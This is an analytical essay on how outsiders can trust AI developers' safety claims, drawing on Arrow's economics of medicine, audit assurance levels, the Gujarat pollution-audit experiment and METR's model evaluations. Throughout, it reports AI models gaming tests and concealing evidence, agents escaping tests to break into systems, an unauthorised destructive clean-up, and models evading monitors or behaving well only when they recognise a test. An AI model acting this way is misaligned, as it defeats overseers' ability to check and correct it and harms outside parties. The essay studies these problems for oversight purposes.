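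*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger is a senior employee and was speaking publicly about his own field, which suggests that Anthropic's staff have some freedom to speak. But a customer could not tell from either man's statement whether a particular model was safe to use.

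David Robinson worked more directly on the assurances, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and in October he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

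In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), the employee's main argument is that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not settle the disagreement, because a company's safeguards can improve every month and still not keep up with its models' capabilities.

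Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he knew how OpenAI produced its reports. But a judgment about culture is hard to check, and OpenAI can answer it with an equally general statement. To show that a particular report was misleading, a former employee would usually need test results or internal messages, which are the company's confidential property. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between that and Robinson's departure, and the company may have had good grounds. Other employees could still conclude that it is safer to leave with a general warning than to disclose the evidence for it.

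## Licensing, certification and who pays the auditor

Outsiders who cannot rely on a developer's charter or its staff can ask the state to control who may sell AI, or who may vouch for it. Arrow described three policies towards a trade whose customers struggle to judge quality. The state can license the trade and exclude everyone who doesn't qualify. The state or a private body can certify those who meet a standard and leave customers free to use the rest, as medical boards do with specialists. Or the state can let customers choose for themselves.

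Arrow wrote that the best policy depends on how hard it is for customers to choose unaided and on what happens when they choose badly. Slow chatbots don't need a licensing system, because customers can easily notice the slowness and it does little harm. The case for certification or licensing is much stronger for a security flaw in an AI agent, which is hard for a customer to find and may be disastrous.

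These tests concern buyers' mistakes, but some people harmed by AI never bought it. If a system is worth $10 more to its buyer than it costs, and does $20 of harm to strangers, an accurate label will not stop the sale, but a licensing authority could.

Licensing also does damage by restricting supply and raising prices. Arrow thought the extra physicians under open entry would be less able on average, so the number of physicians kept out overstates the loss. Licensing excludes cheaper substitutes too. For example, Arrow noted that people with much less training than a physician could give immunisations. He considered licences that cover only some activities, but expected them to be harder to enforce. Enforcing them would be harder still for AI, because the same model can draft a letter or control a machine.

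The economist Reuben Kessel pointed out to Arrow that medical licensing guarantees a doctor's training, but not that the doctor will continue to perform well as medicine changes. A licence for an AI system could go out of date much faster, since a developer may change the system within weeks of the examination.

### What a frontier AI audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims and that governments oversee the auditors. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and concentrates on models the public cannot download. Several of its authors work for METR and other evaluation organisations, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposal.

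Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the company. For example, an auditor who finds that a public chatbot is well controlled learns little about an internal version with wider permissions. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs but not the tests from which the agents escaped.

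The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring safety failures | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
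| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, safety records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
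| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, and compares written policies with what staff actually do. An AAL-3 auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

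Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies whose systems came within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn came closer to AAL-2, but it covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

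In January 2026 AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 impossible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The main obstacle is making sure that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, without leaving an obvious trace. Auditors would therefore need a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. They would also need ways to inspect secrets without leaking them, and researchers have tried the most promising tools only on small systems.

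An audit can be worth these costs because many customers share the benefit. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, a developer's safety tests saved them $5 million a year and cost $1 million, but deployers would not pay for tests they could not verify. If a $1 million audit solved that problem, the developer and deployers together would still be $3 million a year better off. An AAL-1 audit might not solve it, since the auditor would probably have to accept the developer's word about much of the testing.

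A $1 million audit would use 5 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, and half for one that earns $2 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory audits might lead small companies to abandon products. Arrow raised the same concern about medical licensing, which can exclude cheaper substitutes. This is a reason to require less of developers whose systems can do less harm.

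Brundage and colleagues would address the problem Kessel identified by making a certificate lapse when the developer changes something important. Nobody has yet agreed which changes are important enough. Too strict a rule would require constant re-examination, while too loose a rule would keep certificates valid for systems that have changed substantially since the audit.

### Who would license the auditors?

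Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, one that could withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise the auditors of listed American companies after the energy company Enron collapsed. Those auditors had relied heavily on fees from a few large clients.

Accreditation would restrict the already small supply of auditors, just as medical licensing restricts the supply of physicians. In late 2025, specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. They would also let people without accreditation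 do limited technical work, an arrangement similar to the partial licences Arrow considered.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further than auditing by proposing that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answerable to the public. Governments could instead set the goals and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. CSIS's proposal is narrower, because the independent organisations it would license would mainly verify what developers do.

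A private regulator is tempted to be lenient if the companies it regulates can switch to a different one. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but it would first have to recognise the leniency, and the scheme exists because governments lack expertise. Officials could judge regulators by results when failures are frequent, but not when the concern is catastrophe, because a lax regulator might go years without one. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee, although that has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

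Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. Developers would then have less reason to prevent harm, and the people harmed would be less likely to be compensated.

Existing laws rely more on disclosure than on compulsory audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both centre on a published safety framework, and SB 53, as enacted in 2025, does not require developers to hire an auditor.

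The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, as far as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following the code complies with the EU AI Act. Many developers had signed by the end of 2025, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets suppliers assess their own compliance for most of the "high-risk" uses it lists, such as screening job applicants.

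The exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator may be necessary while there are so few evaluators, but it weakens the requirement, because a developer that dislikes the available evaluators has a reason to judge them unqualified. The code also leaves developers to arrange their own evaluations, the practice that did so much damage in Gujarat.

### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor the factory chooses and pays. The rules allowed the regulator to ban dishonest auditors and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, even though taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not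 taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of a sample of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, judged against the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000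 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Audit reports under the old system were largely fictional. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
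|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. But 39 per cent is far more than 14 per cent, so some false reporting continued.

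Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

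The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extreme readings at factories under the old rules. It shrinks by almost half when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but describe both figures as tentative.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also explain why one change alone might fail. Without repeat measurements, an auditor who was paid more could simply keep the extra money. Repeat measurements would be less effective if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

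### What AI auditing could copy

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year into a fund, it could pay for ten basic AAL-2 audits, and no auditor would depend on a particular developer for its fees. In other fields, auditors often have to keep each client below 10 or 15 per cent of their revenue. To stay below 15 per cent, an auditor would need at least seven equal clients, which would be hard to find in an industry with so few leading developers.

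Brundage and colleagues discuss pools run by regulators, levies on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress on an alternative by the end of 2026. Whoever controls the fund could also pressure auditors. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed might be as reluctant to hear bad news as the companies are.

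A pool would not solve METR's main problem, since METR already takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to examine them. In Gujarat, the law required factories to be audited, and they could not dismiss an auditor the researchers had assigned. AI auditors would need a similar right to enter and see records.

Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all measuring the same pollutants. But AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, every developer will get that organisation. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would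 give the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

Occasional repeat checks deter much less cheating when each auditor has few clients. If one in five reports is checked again at random, an auditor that falsifies reports on ten factories has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one repeat check, while an AI auditor that falsifies a single report has a 20 per cent chance. A regulator would therefore have to repeat a much larger share of AI audits, perhaps all of the important ones, which would cost more and occupy scarce experts.

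Repeat checks would have an advantage in AI because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model and its settings for someone else to test, whereas pollution may change between two visits. But the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same substances as the auditors by the same standard methods, while two honest AI evaluators may use different tests and reach different conclusions. A bonus for agreement would encourage them to copy each other. The bonus is safer for simple facts, such as whether a monitor was running, than for an overall judgement of risk.

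Having few auditors could also make each one's reputation more valuable. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated audit markets need oversight. In their pollution study, more honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them, so an AI audit without consequences may improve the reports without changing much else.

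### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does, so that whoever profits from it also bears the cost. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this can fail when a developer is more optimistic about its system than the rest of society and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

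Suppose a system would bring its users $100 million in benefits, all of which the developer can collect through its prices. Society thinks the system is equally likely to do $20 million or $220 million of harm to others, an average of $120 million, so on those odds it is not worth releasing. The developer thinks the worse outcome has only a one-in-five chance, so it expects $60 million of harm. If the government promises to charge the developer for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to make $40 million and releases the system.

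If the government doubled the charge, this developer would expect to pay $120 million and would withhold its system. But another developer might agree with society that its own system would bring $100 million in benefits and do $90 million of harm. Under the doubled charge, it would expect to pay $180 million and would withhold the system, even though the benefits exceed the harm. The government cannot set the right charge for each developer without knowing what each believes.

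A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of harm avoids this problem once a system is ready for full release, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that the tax may lead to too much experimentation beforehand. An optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator, so it overestimates the trial's value.

The proposed solution is for the regulator to decide directly. It either approves the system at once or requires a limited trial and sets the number of users. After the trial, it allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Suppose that, in the example, a trial with 5 per cent of users would reveal which level of harm is correct. The trial costs society an average of $1 million, which is 5 per cent of the expected $20 million loss from full release. Half the time the trial shows the lower level of harm, and full release then brings a gain of $80 million. The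 policy is therefore worth $39 million on average, compared with nothing for an outright ban.

Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Authorities have also used pilot programmes for self-driving cars.

The case for staged release depends on how one models the problem. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing would be enough. They favoured combining compulsory testing with liability for harm, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The May 2026 version keeps the two-stage policy, but that policy is best only by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator is assumed to share. A regulator that is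 too fearful or too complacent will make the wrong decisions.

The 2025 model has a single developer, who cannot lose customers to a rival during a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research by Callander and Li (2024) suggesting that competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed companies. The model also assumes that the developer can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers, but not one that thieves have copied or thousands of people have downloaded.

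### Can a limited trial reveal a rare harm?

The model makes the chance of learning something depend on the size of the trial. With μ users in the trial, that chance is

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

up to a maximum of 1. Here κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning, and α, which is at most 1, describes how quickly small trials become informative. If certainty requires the whole population, a trial with 1 per cent of it has a 1 per cent chance of success when α is 1, a 10 per cent chance when α is 0.5, and a 63 per cent chance when α is 0.1. Guerreiro and colleagues do not estimate these values for AI, and they probably differ greatly from one danger to another.

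A modest trial can reveal a failure that occurs once in a million requests, provided someone recognises it. If 1,000 people each make 20 requests a day for 30 days, the chance of at least one failure is about 45 per cent. With 5,000 people it is about 95 per cent.

A trial of this kind is nearly useless for assessing the risk of catastrophe. If full release would cause one disaster a century on average, a year-long trial with 1 per cent of the normal use has about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a year without one. Criminals may also wait for full release before revealing a method of attack.

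Experts who deliberately look for weaknesses can do much better, because they don't have to wait for a user to run into one. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this "red-teaming" and ordinary user trials as the same thing, although a few skilled attackers may find in a week what a million customers would never encounter. A regulator worried about rare harm should therefore care more about who conducts the trial than how many people take part. Even experts can miss a danger if the system behaves differently when tested.

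The trial can also be dangerous. In the model, the harm during a trial grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, because OpenAI was still testing them internally. A regulator that controlled only sales to the public would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

Finally, in the model, all trial results become public. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to report their pollution, but the regulator received false readings because the factories hired the people who took them. If a regulator lets developers choose and pay their own testers, it could run a well-designed trial and still approve the wrong systems.

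## Why an AI system is not a patient: the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an honest tester with good access may be unable to measure an AI model. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was and got three answers, the highest more than 20 times the lowest.

METR's measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a person would need for the task and not, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, by how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR's usual method is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon,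 the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends mostly on a few long ones.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the problem as intended. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depends on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

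| Attempts judged to be cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the attempt as a success can overstate it. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three rules also depend on METR having spotted the cheating, and METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

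METR therefore did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied, so the failure of its own test made it more dependent on the developer.

Besides cheating, evaluators face a shortage of hard tasks. In the same month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not have enough hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes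 capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

### When fewer faults are a bad sign

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed such incidents and told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to penalise the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions.

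A later model with far fewer visible faults could therefore be more worrying. It might behave better, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that conventional testing before release cannot distinguish between the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

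In September OpenAI released a model with fewer visible faults. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains evidence for that assurance, but also evidence that fits METR's worry.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
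| Tried to get round a restriction in simulated office work | 64% | 19% |
| Severe misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test in those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first two rows record what the models did, so they are good evidence that Astra breaks fewer rules in tests. The fall in severe flags is weaker evidence. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the coding tasks from the model's reasoning, and found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall could therefore be due to Astra revealing less. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly when researchers told it to try.

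Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

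### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than their predecessors.

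These scores measure what models can do when asked. It is harder to tell whether they think about tests unprompted, because they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's awareness of tests is likewise "not always verbalized". A developer can count remarks about being tested to spot unrealistic tests, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but their absence doesn't prove that a model is unaware.

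Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task may also look more like a test. In one case, a model suspected a test and went ahead with a hazardous pour because it guessed that the testers wanted it done. Experiments that add thoughts about testing to a model's reasoning, or remove them, are better evidence of cause. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, doing so changed how often models acted covertly.

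A simple model shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction m of real cases, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will observe misbehaviour in a fraction

m(1 − r)

of their tests. An older model that misbehaves in 4 per cent of real cases and recognises 10 per cent of tests will fail 3.6 per cent of them. A newer model that misbehaves in 8 per cent of real cases but recognises 60 per cent of tests will fail only 3.2 per cent. The newer model looks slightly safer, although it is twice as dangerous.

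OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) points out that a model may also make the opposite error and act carelessly because it wrongly believes nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but OpenAI reports that the institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

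Patients also respond to being treated. Arrow mentions placebos, which can produce real effects through the patient's relationship with the physician. Medical researchers therefore often give some patients a dummy pill and don't tell patients which pill they have taken. AI testers similarly try to make their tests look like real work. For its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI continued real past conversations and asked another model to pick the original version from each pair. With Astra, that model picked the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in nearly a tenth of the tasks. A patient also usually wants an accurate diagnosis, whereas training may have rewarded a model for passing tests by any means.

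### Buyer, examined object and victim

Arrow's patient pays for the treatment, is examined by the physician, and suffers if the treatment fails. With AI, a user or deployer pays, testers examine the model, and the people harmed may have had no part in the sale.

This weakens the protection that trust can give. A physician's loyalty to the patient is loyalty to the person at risk, but a developer's loyalty to its customers protects strangers only when the strangers' interests coincide with the customers'. An agent may serve its user very well at someone else's expense.

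A patient can consent to an examination by a second doctor, but a deployer who wants a second opinion on an unreleased model needs the developer's permission.

A patient can consent to the risks of an operation, but a deployer can't consent to danger on a stranger's behalf. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the review found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached the working systems of outside organisations. That is about one in 47,000 runs, but the organisations hadn't agreed to take part in the tests.

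A user's consent may not cover what an agent does. OpenAI describes an incident in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

Payment by results is also less effective here than in medicine. Under Arrow's ideal insurance, a patient's payment depends on their own recovery. A deployer that paid only for completed work would still have no reason to consider harm to strangers. It might also reward cheating, because a client who judged GPT-5.6 Sol's work only by whether it passed a test would pay even when the model had cheated and the test failed to detect it.

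Arrow mentions a popular belief that the Chinese once paid their physicians while healthy but stopped paying when they fell sick. Under a similar contract, a deployer might pay a developer for as long as the system caused no harm. But if the system harmed strangers, the deployer might never hear of it and would keep paying.

Deployers have more trouble than patients learning from outcomes, because the harm can fall on someone else. A patient whose treatment fails usually knows that they are still ill, but a deployer can be pleased with an AI system that has damaged another party's systems. Even the developer may learn of the damage late, as Anthropic did when it reviewed tests it had already run.

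### A hazard that the seller creates

Physicians mostly treat illnesses they did not cause, but an AI developer vouches for the safety of something that is dangerous only because the developer built it. This reverses the seller's bias. A physician who charges for each treatment gains by finding more illness, while a developer gains by finding less danger in its own model, because any danger it finds may force it to delay the sale and pay for a fix.

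A patient who refuses treatment is still ill, but if a developer never builds a model, society avoids its dangers as well as losing its benefits. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to delay an AI system than to delay an urgent operation, though the case for delay also depends on how valuable the system would be.

The developer may also lack the knowledge that makes a physician worth trusting. OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its own reasoning significantly better than earlier models. Publishing this in the system card reduced the inequality of information between OpenAI and the public, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause at the time.

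Arrow's account allows for some shared ignorance, since he saw licensing as a response to general uncertainty about treatment rather than to the physician's superior knowledge. But a medical licence is reassuring because examiners have a reasonable idea of what a competent physician should know. Nobody can write as good an exam for a property of AI models that researchers can't reliably measure. Licensing would have to wait for better research, and sellers may do too little of it, as in the laboratory experiments with uncertain diagnoses.

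### Can Arrow's argument do without the patient?

A defender of the comparison could reply that Arrow's argument requires only a buyer who cannot judge the consequences of a purchase and a seller whom both sides believe to know more, whether or not anyone examines the buyer's body. This is a good reply when the buyer is a deployer and the seller is a developer. Deployers still want guarantees that they cannot check, and a model that recognises tests makes the consequences of buying it even harder to judge.

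Arrow also discussed harm to strangers, using immunisation as his example. He thought it impractical for people who refuse immunisation to compensate their neighbours, or for the neighbours to pay them to accept it, and concluded that society would need subsidies, taxes or compulsion. His reasoning about contagion supports a law requiring developers to test their models for dangers to outsiders, which would be a form of compulsion.

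Arrow spent little time on contagion because he thought economists already understood it, even though he considered public health more important than all the rest of medical care. He explained trust, professional ethics and licensing as responses to a different problem, which is that buyers can't judge what they are getting. Strangers would be in danger even if every deployer became an expert on AI. The contagion argument is therefore a good reason to regulate AI, but not a reason to think the developer resembles a physician.

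### Drug approval and the Volkswagen scandal

Drug approval is a better comparison for a seller that creates a hazard it doesn't fully understand. Since 1938, American law has required manufacturers to provide evidence that new drugs are safe, and since 1962, evidence that they work. Before the trials, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator knows what a new drug will do to people. Trials produce that knowledge, and because the manufacturer cannot sell the drug without them, it has less to gain from remaining ignorant.

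Drugs can also harm people who did not choose to take them. Around 1960, thalidomide injured thousands of children whose mothers had used it during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, the American official who reviewed the drug, delayed its approval because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate.

The drug comparison is less useful for tests that a product can recognise, because a drug does not respond to being in a trial, although patients may. Drug manufacturers also seek approval for particular uses, whereas people can use a general AI model for thousands of purposes that no trial covered.

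Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software switched on the car's full pollution controls. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The scandal also harmed people who hadn't bought the cars. The cars drove well, so their owners had little reason to complain, while everyone nearby breathed the pollution. Yet in the main American settlement of 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to about $10 billion on buying back cars and compensating their owners, and only $2.7 billion on reducing pollution.

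| | Medical care | New drug | Volkswagen diesel | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The patient's body | The drug | The car | The model |
| Who may suffer | Mostly the patient | Mostly the patient | Anyone nearby | Users, deployers and strangers |
| Did the seller create the hazard? | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the seller understand the hazard? | Partly | Often not before trials | Yes | Often only partly |
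| Can the thing examined respond to the test? | Yes | No | Yes, by design | Yes, possibly without anyone intending it |

Volkswagen is a poor comparison for shared ignorance, because its engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests. Investigators could look for the code and ask who had approved it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training, without its developers programming it to do so. A developer might therefore honestly report good test results without knowing that the model had recognised the tests.

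Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem when they drove two Volkswagen models with portable measuring equipment and found 5 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxide emissions. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because ordinary cars were easy to obtain. Outsiders can do the same only with AI models that the developer has released.

The European Union began requiring emissions tests on the road in 2017. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real use, as OpenAI now does when Astra uses software tools for customers. A few drives can expose a polluting car because it releases nitrogen oxides on every journey, but a model might do something catastrophic only once in millions of tasks. Models may also respond to being monitored. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which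 occasionally let it escape detection.
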